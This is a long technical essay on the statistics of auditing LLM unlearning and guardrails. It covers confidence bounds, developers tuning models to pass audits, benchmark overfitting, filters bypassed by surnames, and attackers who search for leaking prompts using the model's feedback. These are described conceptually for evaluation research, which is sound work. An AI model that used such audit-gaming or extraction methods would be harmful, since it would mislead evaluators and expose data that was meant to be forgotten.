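A tester who picks each attempt at random with known probabilities can reweight the results to estimate the average under a fixed D, even if earlier results influence those probabilities. Every attack with weight in D must have some chance of selection. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) belongs to a line of work on confidence bounds that stay valid under this kind of adaptive sampling.

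An auditor's choice of when to stop is easier to handle than the choice of what to try. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a bound that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a tester can check the results after every answer and stop once they are good enough. The answers must still be independent draws for one prompt. With no violations in 300 answers and a 5% error allowance, its upper limit is about 10%, compared with 1% for the ordinary bound. Most of the gap is due to Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't take into account that rare events vary little. By the running-score argument, an auditor who has seen no recoveries can stop at any point and use the ordinary bound. But the auditor can't discard a run that had a recovery and start another.

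### Choosing the model after seeing the results

This report has so far treated the model as fixed and the attacks as random. But developers often test a version, change it, test it again and release whichever version passes, so the released model depends on the test results.

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models, and the average recovery rate p is 1% for every one of them. A single candidate gets through 300 independent attempts without a recovery with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If the passes are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of the 20 gets through is about 63%. The developer then releases that model with a bound of 0.99%, which is (just) wrong. The released model is no better than the other 19. (If all the candidates face the same 300 attacks, they will tend to pass or fail together, and the chance is lower. For 20 models with identical success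 sets, it is still 4.9%.)

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the error allowance among the candidates. Each one gets 5%/20 = 0.25%, and the bound becomes

1 − 0.0025^(1/300) ≈ 2.0%.

The correction doesn't require independent passes. The auditor can even reuse the same 300 attacks, so long as the developer learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Under those rules, a developer submitting a fourth candidate has heard only three fails, so the developer could have written down all 20 candidates before the auditor drew any attacks.

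*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies corrections of this kind automatically. It adjusts for every pairwise comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report. But it can count only the models that someone enters, and a developer who gets more than a pass or a fail could have built many more models in response to that feedback than the 20 that exist.

Dividing the 5% by the number of models the developer might have submitted, across all possible auditor responses, shows how quickly the bound grows. If the developer hears only pass or fail but continues after a pass, 20 rounds allow about a million possible models, and the bound rises to 5.5%. If the developer stops at the first pass but hears the number of recoveries each time, the bound rises to 31%. With only two rounds, if the auditor reveals after the first which of 300 numbered attacks worked, without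 showing their content, there are 2^300 possible reports. Each might lead to a different second model, so the bound is about 50%.

If the developer sees the attacks themselves, this method gives no bound. For example, suppose p is 20% and the first audit runs 300 prompts, 60 of which recover the knowledge. The developer adds a filter that blocks those 60 exact prompts. A second run of the same 300 recovers nothing, and the auditor reports a bound of 1%. But the recovery rate for new prompts from D is still about 20%, provided D contains enough prompts that repeats are rare.

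*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork et al., 2014) describes the general form of this problem. An analyst has a sample from some distribution and asks a series of questions about the distribution, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats each question as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible data point, and the analyst wants the function's average over the whole distribution. In an unlearning audit, the data points are attacks, and each model defines a function that equals 1 on its success set S and 0 elsewhere, with average p under D. A developer who revises the model after seeing an audit's result is choosing a new question based on an earlier answer.

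*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) shows that answers remain trustworthy if the whole exchange between the analyst and the data can be described briefly. A short exchange can lead to only a limited number of models, so the reasoning is the same as when counting possible models. Differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit the influence of any one data point, also keeps the answers trustworthy. The paper uses these results to build a reusable holdout. The analyst can use one dataset freely but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm that restricts what it reveals. In *The Generic Holdout*, analysts likewise form hypotheses on an exploration set and confirm them on protected data before publication.

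### Benchmarks that everyone can read

Unlearning research has mostly lacked that separation. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu et al., 2024) looked at 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with fixed sets of questions about what the model should forget and what it should retain. Almost half used one of the same five benchmarks. Anyone designing a new method can read these questions first, and Thaker and colleagues argue that the benchmarks encourage people to fit their methods to the questions.

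Their clearest demonstration uses a deliberately crude method of their own. TOFU, one of the five benchmarks, contains questions and answers about fictional authors, and nearly every pair includes an author's full name. Thaker and colleagues left the model unchanged, so it still had all the information, and added a filter that refuses to answer if the question or the response contains the name of an author on the forget list. The filter refused at least 99.7% of the forget questions at each of three forget-set sizes and let through every answer about the other authors. It missed one question-and-answer pair, which contained only a surname.

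Thaker and colleagues found something similar in ECO, a method that trains a classifier to spot questions about forbidden topics and then corrupts those questions before they reach the model. On WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the evaluation software adds a line naming the topic before each question. The harmless questions tended to come from topics with "college" in the name, and the classifier had learned to detect that word. With the line removed, its accuracy fell from 100% to 37%, worse than guessing. (The team examined the first version of the ECO paper.) In two other papers, researchers trained on the same test set they used for their reported results, although the benchmark supplies separate held-out data.

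Holding out questions gives limited evidence that a result generalises. Thaker and colleagues trained their own classifier on half the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. The model's score on the unseen biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.7%, so the classifier hadn't merely memorised its training questions. But a classifier they trained on WMDP's documents instead did no better than chance on the multiple-choice questions. Success on held-out multiple-choice questions is therefore evidence only about other multiple-choice questions, and D has to be understood as covering only those.

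Some of the failures that Thaker and colleagues report did not come from tuning. When they joined a TOFU question about a forgotten author to one about a retained author, the model with ECO answered both correctly and so revealed the forgotten name. Joining the questions changes D, so a fresh sample of single-author questions would not have caught this failure. They therefore recommend using held-out questions in formats that developers haven't seen and stating explicitly whether the adversary asks ordinary questions or the worst ones available.

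### Keeping tuning and certification apart

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply the separation to a related problem in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*. Their guardrail is a language model that reads an input or an output and replies "block" or "allow" according to its system prompt (its standing instructions). They want a prompt that lets through as much harmless traffic as possible while missing at most a chosen share of attacks. Each system prompt corresponds to a candidate model in an unlearning audit, and each missed attack corresponds to a recovery.

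They divide the data into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. Their simpler procedure, CPS, generates 20 candidate prompts from the training data alone. It computes a Clopper-Pearson bound for each on the certification data, with the error allowance divided by 20, and keeps those whose bound is below the target. Dividing the allowance is the Bonferroni correction from above, and it is valid here because CPS fixes the 20 prompts before using the certification data. The drawback is that all 20 can fail, as happened in four of twelve settings with prompt-injection attacks.

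The other procedure, CRISP, writes new prompts in response to earlier certification results. To do this safely, it accesses the certification attacks only through a reusable holdout called Guess-and-Check. For each new prompt, the algorithm first computes a bound on the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is too high. Otherwise, it also computes a bound on the certification data. If the training bound is more conservative, the algorithm releases that bound, which reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, it releases a rounded version of the certification result and counts that release against a budget. The search must stop when the budget runs out. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all twelve settings.

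Jawad and colleagues also checked the guarantee by repeating the whole procedure on 50 random splits of one dataset. CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits with a target of 20%, and in all 50 with a target of 30%. The missed-attack rate on the test data never exceeded the target, although the guarantee allowed this 10% of the time. This is reassuring but not a very strong test, because the average missed-attack rates were 9% and 15%, well below the targets, and the splits overlapped, since they all came from one pool of examples.

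An unlearning developer could do the same by patching the model against one set of attacks, freezing it, and having an auditor draw a new set. The auditor should draw from different families if the result is meant to generalise beyond those used in tuning. If the developer tunes on 15 paraphrases and the auditor certifies with 15 others, the result applies only to new paraphrases. A fresh sample also does not remove the correlation within families. With 10 families of 30 attacks, r = 0.5 and 20 candidates judged by pass or fail, correcting for both the correlation and the selection among candidates raises the bound from 1% to about 27%.

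Suppose an auditor writes down D, draws 300 attacks from it independently, and runs them on a frozen model whose developer has never seen them. If none succeeds, the 1% bound on p is valid. Jawad and colleagues state that their own certificate assumes independent draws from the calibration distribution and doesn't cover adaptive adversaries. They also gave an attacker up to 100 altered versions of each attack and counted a success if any version got through. Two prompts from ordinary optimisers, which had missed 37% and 33% of attacks in the standard test, missed 80% after 40 and 100 versions respectively. A CRISP prompt certified at 10% stayed at or below 7%. That is a good result, but it comes from 30 attacks, too few to rule out a rate of 19%, and Jawad and colleagues present it as a diagnostic outside the guarantee.

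The 1% in the repaired unlearning audit is still only a bound on p. The repairs don't change the success set S, so someone who already knows an attack in S can still use it.

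## From the average attack to the worst attack

An audit with 300 independent attempts and no recoveries supports the claim that an attack drawn from D succeeds with probability at most 1%. A provider would usually prefer to tell the public that no attack of a certain kind succeeds. If C is the class of attacks in question, such as all prompts of up to 20 tokens, the two claims are:

Average claim: D(S) ≤ 1%.

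Worst-case claim: no attack in C is in S.

The average claim can be true even if some attacks succeed, as long as D gives them little weight, but a single successful attack makes the worst-case claim false, regardless of D.

(C has to exclude attacks that supply the knowledge themselves. A prompt that quotes the forgotten phone number can get the number out of a model that never saw it, and so can retraining on the forget set. If C included these, even a model trained from scratch without the data would fail.)

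Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, draws the same distinction for image classifiers, which should give the same answer when an image changes slightly. In the worst-case version, a tester tries to determine whether any image within a given distance of the original is misclassified. In the probabilistic version, the tester chooses a distribution over those images and estimates how often a random one gets a different answer. Zhao defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the answer stays the same, so p corresponds to one minus that probability.

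Zhao also argues that large models often don't need the worst-case version in benign environments, where nobody is choosing the changes, and links that version to security work instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that training against worst-case changes is too conservative, and proposes robustness to most changes rather than all.

A bound on p is a claim about "most" in this sense. If p is at most 1%, every attack fails except those in S, which has at most 1% of D's weight. That might satisfy a provider who worries only about ordinary users stumbling on a forgotten fact, provided D resembles what ordinary users type. But an attacker is looking for a member of S.

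### Weaknesses that sampling misses

S can have zero probability under D and still contain usable attacks. If the auditor's generator writes only English prompts and the model leaks only in Welsh, then p = 0, and more draws won't find the leak.

S can also be a tiny part of what D can produce. Suppose a generator fills six slots in a prompt, with 50 equally likely options for each, so it can produce about 15.6 billion prompts. If exactly one of them recovers the knowledge, p is about 6 in 100 billion, but that prompt is as easy to type as any other.

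Now take two models. Model A has no weakness in C at all, and model B has a success set with probability 0.0001 under D. In 300 independent draws, A never shows a recovery, and B shows none with probability

0.9999^300 ≈ 97%.

No analysis of the results can reliably distinguish A from B. A rule that passes any model after 300 failed attacks will pass B 97% of the time, and a rule that rejects such a model will always reject A. Randomizing the rule helps little, since its chance of rejecting B can exceed its chance of rejecting A by at most three percentage points. An auditor who thought A and B equally likely before the audit should put the probability of A at about 51% after seeing 300 failures.

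More draws will separate these two models. With about 30,000, B has a 95% chance of showing at least one recovery. But a model C with a success set of probability one in a million would pass that larger audit 97% of the time. For any number of draws, a weak model with a small enough S will nearly always pass.

The 1% bound is correct for A, B and C. It just isn't evidence about which of them the auditor has.

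Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, produced real pairs of this kind. They used a toy task rather than unlearning, with the advantage that D is exact and the right answer is always known. Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and a neural network must classify which sphere it is on.

One network, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million fresh random ones. By the method used for the 1% bound, that gives an upper bound of about 1.5 errors in 10 million. A search with feedback then started from random points and moved each one along its sphere in whatever direction most increased the network's error, and it found misclassified points. Because every point stayed on its sphere, the random sampler could in principle have drawn the misclassified ones.

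Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose behaviour depends on 500 coefficients. It makes no errors if and only if every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training with an unlimited supply of fresh points, all 500 coefficients were in range, so the network was provably perfect. After training on a fixed set of a million points, 325 were out of range, so the network does make errors, but a random test of 20 million points found none.

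The paper's text gives an estimated error rate of about 10^-20 for the flawed network, while a figure caption for a network trained on the same number of examples gives 10^-11 and 394 bad coefficients. Both estimates come from a normal approximation, which can be inaccurate for such rare events. Even at 10^-11, a sample of 20 million would have only a 0.02% chance of containing an error. Gilmer and colleagues could tell the perfect network from the flawed one because they could read the coefficients instead of relying on test results, but nobody can read a large language model this way.

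A small error rate also doesn't mean that the errors are far away. For this task, Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. If a network gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong, that distance is at most about 0.10. With an error rate of one in 10 million, the limit is about 0.23, so making errors 100,000 times rarer little more than doubles it. The proof depends on the geometry of a high-dimensional sphere, so these numbers don't transfer to prompts, but the result does show that errors can be rare under D and still easy to reach.

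Training can improve a model's average case while making its worst case worse. When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network from a perfect solution and continued training, its average loss fell while its worst-case loss rose rapidly, and their search found errors again after 1,000 steps. Average loss could fall even from a state with no errors because it measures the network's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a similar result in earlier work on classifiers, where adding random changes to the training inputs improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero. A developer who keeps patching a model until p is small may therefore have done nothing to stop the worst attacks.

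### What carries over to a different attacker

The bound on p also constrains some attackers who don't draw from D. Suppose an attacker draws from a distribution Q, so that their chance of success is Q(S). If Q is close enough to D, Q(S) can't be much larger than p.

One way to measure the resemblance is the density ratio Q(a)/D(a), which is how many times likelier the attacker is than the auditor to use attack a. Suppose this ratio is at most M for every attack. Adding up over the attacks in S gives

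Q(S) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ M·D(a) = M·p.

With p = 1%, the attacker's chance of success is at most 10% when M is 10, but the bound rises to 100% when M is 100, which doesn't limit the attacker.

In the earlier suite of 240 paraphrases, 50 jailbreaks and 10 relearning runs, for example, only relearning can succeed, and it does so one time in five. An attacker who uses only relearning, and otherwise chooses runs as the auditor did, is 30 times more likely than the auditor to use any given relearning run. Multiplying the average success rate p, which is 0.67%, by 30 gives this attacker's actual success rate of 20%. The auditor doesn't know p and has only the upper bound of 0.99%. Multiplying that by 30 gives a bound of about 30%, slightly looser than the 26% bound from the ten failed relearning runs alone.

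A larger audit can compensate for a larger M. To limit every attacker with M = 10 to a 1% chance of success, the auditor needs a bound of 0.1% on p, which takes about 3,000 independent draws without a recovery. For M = 100, the auditor needs about 30,000. Justifying the value of M is harder, because it has to hold for whatever Q the attacker chooses after studying the model. Records of how people attacked other models may be a poor guide to that choice.

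M depends on the single most extreme ratio, even if the attacker rarely uses the attack in question. An alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio over the attacker's choices:

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) ln(Q(a)/D(a)).

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) includes a proof that, for any set of outcomes B, the terms of this sum that belong to B add up to at least Q(B) ln(Q(B)/D(B)). Write q for Q(S), and apply this to S and to everything outside S:

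KL(Q‖D) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

The right-hand side can be split into the three parts q ln(1/p), (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) and q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The middle part is never negative. The last is never below −ln 2, the value it takes at q = 1/2. So KL(Q‖D) ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, and rearranging gives

Q(S) ≤ (KL(Q‖D) + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

With p = 1% and a divergence of 2 nats, the bound is 2.69/4.61, or about 58%. *Learners that Use Little Information* (Bassily, Moran and colleagues, 2017) proves the same inequality in bits, with 1 in place of ln 2, and uses it to show that a learning algorithm is unlikely to overfit if its output carries little information about its training sample.

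Little is lost in the simplification here. Solving the longer inequality numerically gives 58.1%, compared with 58.5% from the short formula, and an attacker can reach that limit by spending 58.1% of attempts on members of S in the auditor's own proportions. Bassily and colleagues also give a family of examples in which the formula's value converges to the true probability of 50%, so no general improvement on it can be large. (Pinsker's inequality, a better-known result of this kind, would be useless in this case. It allows Q(S) to exceed p by up to the square root of half the divergence, which for 2 nats is 100 percentage points.)

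The short formula is much too pessimistic when Q is close to D. If the attacker samples attacks exactly as the auditor does, the divergence is zero and the true rate is 1%, but the formula gives 15%. The table compares the two bounds for four attackers, with p = 1% throughout. The rare attack in the last two rows has probability one in a million under D.

| Attacker | M | KL (nats) | Bound from M | Bound from KL | Highest possible success rate |
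|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from D | 1 | 0 | 1% | 15% | 1% |
| Uses only a tenth of D, in the same proportions | 10 | 2.3 | 10% | 65% | 10% |
| Draws from D 90% of the time, otherwise uses one rare attack | about 100,000 | 1.06 | none | 38% | 10.9% |
| Always uses one rare attack | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | none | none | 100% |

The divergence is sometimes the better measure, as with the attacker in the third row. One rare attack makes M very large, but the attacker uses it only a tenth of the time, so the average logarithm stays small.

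Both bounds in the last row are vacuous. An attacker who always uses attack a has a density ratio of 1/D(a) and a divergence of ln(1/D(a)), and both are infinite if D gives attack a zero weight. A sharper inequality couldn't fix this, because a bound on p usually doesn't determine whether attack a is in S.

The exception is an attack with a weight in D of more than 1%. If p is at most 1%, such an attack can't be in S, because the total weight of S would then exceed 1%. But D can contain fewer than 100 attacks of that size, and each has at least a 95% chance of coming up in 300 draws. So the audit can rule out a few individual attacks, nearly all of which the auditor will have already run. Attackers normally look for one method that works and repeat it, rather than using a random mixture, and neither bound covers that case.

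### When testing can bound a maximum

An auditor can test a worst-case claim directly if C is small enough to run every attack in it. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and uses greedy decoding, and C contains every way of adding a single token to the end of a fixed question. Testing all of C takes 128,000 runs. If none recovers the knowledge, the worst-case claim is true for C, without needing a confidence level.

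Random sampling is a poor substitute for testing every ending. Suppose only one of the 128,000 endings works. If an auditor tests a random selection without repeats, the chance of finding it equals the fraction of C tested, so a 95% chance requires testing 95% of C. By contrast, 300 draws are enough to bound the average over C at 1%, however large C is.

With two added tokens instead of one, C has about 16 billion members. With free choice of a 20-token prompt, it has

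128,000^20 ≈ 10^102.

Testing all of these prompts at a billion per second would take about 10^93 seconds, far longer than the universe's age of roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) describes the same obstacle for image classifiers. A single image from MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, can have more than 10^200 neighbours. Testers therefore search each image's neighbourhood for a limited number of steps, but the model that does better against such a search may not be the more robust one.

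Smoothness can reduce the number of tests by letting each one cover the attacks around it. A yes-or-no result isn't smooth, so the auditor needs a score, such as the probability f(a) that attack a makes the model give the forgotten answer. Suppose that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between attacks, and that every attack in C is within distance ε of one that the auditor tested. Then

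largest value of f in C ≤ largest value tested + L·ε.

For example, suppose the attacker controls only the sampling temperature, from 0 to 2. Twenty test settings, one in the middle of each interval of width 0.1, put every temperature within 0.05 of a test. If L is 0.5 and the highest leak probability among the tested settings is 1%, no temperature leaks with probability above 3.5%. (In practice, the auditor would have to estimate those 20 probabilities from samples, which adds some error.)

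Grids like this need too many tests when the attacker controls more settings. With ten settings and 20 values of each, the grid has about 10 trillion points. A soft prompt of 20 tokens, each made of 4,096 numbers, has 81,920 settings, and trying just two values of each takes more than 10^24,000 tests. Nobody has a distance between ordinary prompts that gives a useful L, because changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer.

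Random points cover high-dimensional spaces poorly. On the inner sphere in *Adversarial Spheres*, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, while the average distance from a point to the nearest error was 0.18. If an auditor had tested all 10,000 points, almost the whole sphere would still have been more than 0.18 from any tested point, leaving plenty of room for undetected errors.

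The auditor also needs an upper bound on L. Comparing the scores of tested attacks gives only a lower bound, because f may change more steeply between attacks that weren't tested. Zhao describes a weaker condition called probabilistic Lipschitzness, under which the smoothness limit holds for a random pair of nearby inputs with probability at least 1 − ε. (This ε is not the distance used above.) Auditors can check this condition by sampling, but it allows exceptions, and a successful attack may be one of them.

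An average error rate can be more useful when the attacker can change an input only slightly. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) turns a classifier with a low average error rate into one that, for most inputs, is guaranteed to withstand every sufficiently small change. On the concentric spheres, the guaranteed distance is smaller than the best achievable. The method works because the attacker starts from a random input and can move it only a little, a restriction that doesn't apply to a person typing questions to a chatbot.

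### Averages over forgotten records

Averages can hide vulnerable people as well as successful attacks. An auditor who tests training records drawn at random learns about a typical record, but a person who asks for deletion wants to know about their own.

Much of the evidence on this comes from membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Success shows that the record left a trace in the model, though it doesn't necessarily reveal the record's contents. In an average-case test, the attacker applies one rule to all records, such as guessing that a record was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. This rule can fail badly on individual records, because some are easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on them.

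Per-record tests correct for this with shadow models, which the tester trains to imitate the target. The tester uses them to learn how a model's output on a record depends on whether it was trained on that record. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) notes that a leading method of this type needs several shadow models for each target record, which takes a lot of computation.

*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) brought per-record tests to unlearning. It frames the test as a game in which a challenger picks a record, either from the forget set or from outside the training data, and the attacker has to tell which group it came from. The paper aims to measure the worst-case leakage of individual records, but it samples those records from an ordinary dataset. Although the attack is tailored to each record, the sample may miss the most exposed ones.

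*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that auditors should also change which records they choose. Many unlearning benchmarks had reported resistance to average-case attacks, but models memorise some records more than others, and the success of membership attacks also varies between records.

The paper notes that attacks often do worse on small, randomly chosen sets of targets, probably because such sets consist mostly of safe records. Unlearning targets usually make up a small part of the training data, often less than 10%, so low leakage from a random forget set is weak evidence about the records that are hardest to unlearn. The paper therefore recommends testing individual records and deliberately including difficult cases.

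In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect in language models. One of their datasets was the Enron email corpus, in which the most common telephone area code, Houston's 713, appears 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 appears once. A random forget set will almost never include the Allentown number.

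They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on the emails, then unlearned 1% of the training data in each of three cases. In the random case, they chose the emails to forget at random, as most evaluations do. In the canary case, they used the same emails but replaced each area code with the rarest one before training. Nothing else in the emails changed, so any difference between these two cases must be due to the area code. In the minority case, they chose real emails with the rarest area codes. They measured leakage by comparing a membership attack's success on the unlearned model with its success on a model retrained without the forgotten data.

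One unlearning method retrains only the last layers of GPT-2. Under one attack, its leakage score was 0.092 in the random case, 0.215 for canaries and 0.223 for minority emails. Across all the methods and attacks for GPT-2 on this dataset, canary and minority leakage exceeded random leakage in all 42 comparisons, and by at least 20% in 38 of them.

The Llama-2 results are less uniform than suggested by the paper's summary, which reports that minorities suffer at least 20% more leakage in most cases. In 12 of the 42 comparisons, the score for minority records was closer to zero than the score for randomly chosen records. Eight of these involved random labels or gradient ascent, methods that can push a model so far from the forgotten text that the excess itself reveals the deletion. For those methods, random selection sometimes overstated the leakage. The general conclusion still holds, because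 the average over random records was a poor estimate for the rare ones, sometimes too low and sometimes too high.

Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the largest score of the three cases. This is better than reporting only the random case, but each score is still an average over a whole forget set of 100 or 500 emails, so the largest score is a maximum over three averages rather than over individuals.

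The people at risk may not be in the forget set. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning algorithms on six datasets, using an attack that compares the model's predictions before and after unlearning, and found that unlearning can make the retained records more susceptible to membership inference. An audit of only the forgotten records would miss this, however carefully it tested each one.

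A bound on the average over people guarantees little for each person. If an audit weights 200 people equally and an attacker targets only one, the density ratio M is 200, so a 1% bound on the average becomes a 200% bound for that person, which rules out nothing.

Unlike the class of all prompts, the list of people is finite and the provider has it, so an auditor can test each person separately. To bound all 200 individual recovery rates at 1%, with 95% confidence that every bound holds, the auditor can divide the 5% error allowance by 200. This requires about 826 independent attempts per person with no recoveries, or some 165,000 in total, which is feasible with automated prompts. Each person's bound still applies only to the average attack from D against that person.

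## Attackers who search using feedback from the model

An auditor draws attacks from D, runs them and publishes a bound, and the provider then releases the model. An attacker chooses an attack after the release, when they can query the model, inspect its weights if the provider has published them, and read the audit report. The report may even help them, since they can skip any attack families it lists as having failed.

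### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Let f be the released model and S(f) its success set. A fixed attacker draws an attack from a distribution Q that doesn't depend on f, so their chance of success is Q(S(f)). An adaptive attacker follows a rule g and uses the attack

a = g(f, A, y₁, …, y_k),

where A is the audit report and y₁ to y_k are the model's responses so far. The attack succeeds if a is in S(f). (Few attackers have all these inputs, and g can ignore the missing ones.) *The Meaning of Attack-Resistant Systems* (2015) defines an attacker on ordinary software in much the same way, as a function that picks the next input using the program's source code and up to k earlier outputs.

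Both the attack and the success set now depend on f, so we cannot treat the attack as drawn independently of the model. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks, and exactly one works on any given model, determined by the random seed used in training. An attack chosen in advance works with probability 1%, but an attacker who can work out the right attack from the model succeeds every time. Each attack fails on 99% of models, yet no model resists every attack. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) describes this gap between oblivious and adaptive adversaries as a change in the order of "for all" and "with high probability".

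*The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) separates two meanings of "adaptive" in this literature. An attacker can know how a defence works, or can adjust the attack in response to what the model does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the first meaning, defining an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. Such an attack may require no feedback from the model. For example, anyone who knew about the TOFU filter that blocks authors' full names could ask about an author by surname. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests defences for models that look up documents before answering, calls its own attack adaptive but minimal, since leaving out a string requires only having read the specification. The rule g covers both meanings.

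A provider can't safely rely on attackers not knowing where the weaknesses are. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about how the defence works, as cryptographers have done since the nineteenth century. They allow small secrets, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't extract them by querying the system. The location of S meets neither condition, because queries can reveal it and the provider can't move it without changing the model.

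Many evaluations nevertheless use fixed attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticizes this practice in academic work on a different problem, malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

### One combination in a million

Suppose an attack has six settings, such as the language, tone and format of a question, and each setting has ten possible values. Exactly one of the million combinations recovers the knowledge. The auditor draws combinations uniformly at random, so p is one in a million, and 300 attempts have a 0.03% chance of finding the combination that works. The auditor almost certainly sees no recoveries and reports a bound of 1% on p, which is correct.

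How long an attacker needs depends on what a failed attempt reveals.

| What the attacker learns from a failed attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Only that it failed | About 500,000 on average, at most 1,000,000 |
| Whether the first three settings are all right | About 1,000 on average, at most 2,000 |
| How many of the six settings are right | At most 60 |
| Which of the six settings are right | At most 10 |

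An attacker who learns how many settings are correct can change one setting at a time and keep the value that gives the highest count, which takes at most ten attempts per setting. If the attacker also learns which settings are correct, they can test all six at once by giving them all the first value, then all the second, and so on.

The model, p and the audit's bound are the same in every row. Although the bound is about 10,000 times the true value of p, the attackers in the last two rows always succeed, with fewer attempts than the auditor made.

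Feedback can help an attacker even when it is unreliable. Suppose the attacker can check one setting at a time, with 60 values to check, and each hint is correct only 60% of the time, with independent errors. If the attacker tries each value about 355 times and goes with the majority, all 60 answers will be right with at least 95% probability. That takes about 21,000 attempts, a lot more than 60 but far fewer than half a million.

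An attacker who has no other knowledge of the model and learns only that each attempt failed gains nothing by adapting, because they could have written the whole list of attempts in advance. If each attack on that list, taken by itself, is a draw from D, the chance that any of m attempts works is at most m·p. A 1% bound on p then limits the chance of success within ten attempts to 10%.

When a failed attempt can produce r different replies, the plan becomes a branching tree. With m attempts, it can lead to

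1 + r + r² + … + r^(m−1)

different attacks. For two possible replies and ten attempts, that is 1,023 attacks, so the same argument multiplies the 1% by 1,023 and gives no limit. This is the calculation that applied to a developer who revises a model after each audit result, except that here the model provides the feedback and the attacker does the revising. The tree also shows how fast a search could possibly be. In the six-setting example, a failed attempt has six possible counts, from zero to five. Eight attempts can therefore lead to at most 335,923 combinations, and no strategy based on the count can guarantee success in fewer than nine.

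A language model's replies are text, so r is enormous, but most differences between replies may have nothing to do with how close an attack came. The value of p doesn't measure how much replies reveal about near misses either. A password checker and a combination lock that clicks at each correct digit can both have a p of one in a million. Engineers design password checkers to reveal nothing about a near miss, whereas an unlearned model may give part of the answer or hesitate before refusing. Providers can hide the probabilities behind a reply, but attackers still see the reply. If providers publish the weights, an attacker can calculate which small changes to an attack make the forgotten answer more likely.

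### Sampling while an adversary watches

The mathematical theory of random sampling against adaptive adversaries includes some encouraging results. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2020), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, study a game with many rounds. In each round, an adversary submits an item and a sampler decides at random whether to keep it. The adversary sees the current sample before choosing the next item, and tries to make the final sample misrepresent the full stream of items.

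The definition of "misrepresent" uses a family R of sets, called ranges. The sample misrepresents the stream if, for some range in R, the share of the sample that falls in the range differs from the share of the stream that does by more than ε. Otherwise, the sample is an ε-approximation of the stream. In an audit, the items would be attacks, and each range would be the set of attacks that succeed against a model the auditor might have to judge.

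If the adversary has to choose the whole stream in advance, the necessary sample size is of the order of

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and d is the VC dimension of the family. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of items that the ranges can split in every possible way. For ranges of the form "all numbers up to b", it is 1. Given two numbers, no such range contains the larger without the smaller.

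An adversary who watches the sample can defeat this guarantee even when d is 1. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, the next number is halfway between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise it is halfway between 0 and 0.5. The adversary keeps halving the interval this way, so each new number is larger than everything in the sample and smaller than everything the sampler discarded. If the sampler keeps each item with probability 10%, the final sample is the smallest tenth of the stream, and its median is near the stream's 5th percentile.

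Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a larger sample fixes the problem. For reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of fixed size k as items arrive, it is enough to have

k ≥ 2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²,

where |R| is the number of ranges. In effect, ln|R| replaces the VC dimension. With a million possible values of b, an ε of 10 percentage points and a δ of 5%, this requires about 3,500 items. They also prove that some increase of this kind is unavoidable for certain families, including one with VC dimension 1. But they call the halving attack "theoretical only", because it needs a new binary digit for every item. A stream of 300 items would need numbers with about 300 binary digits.

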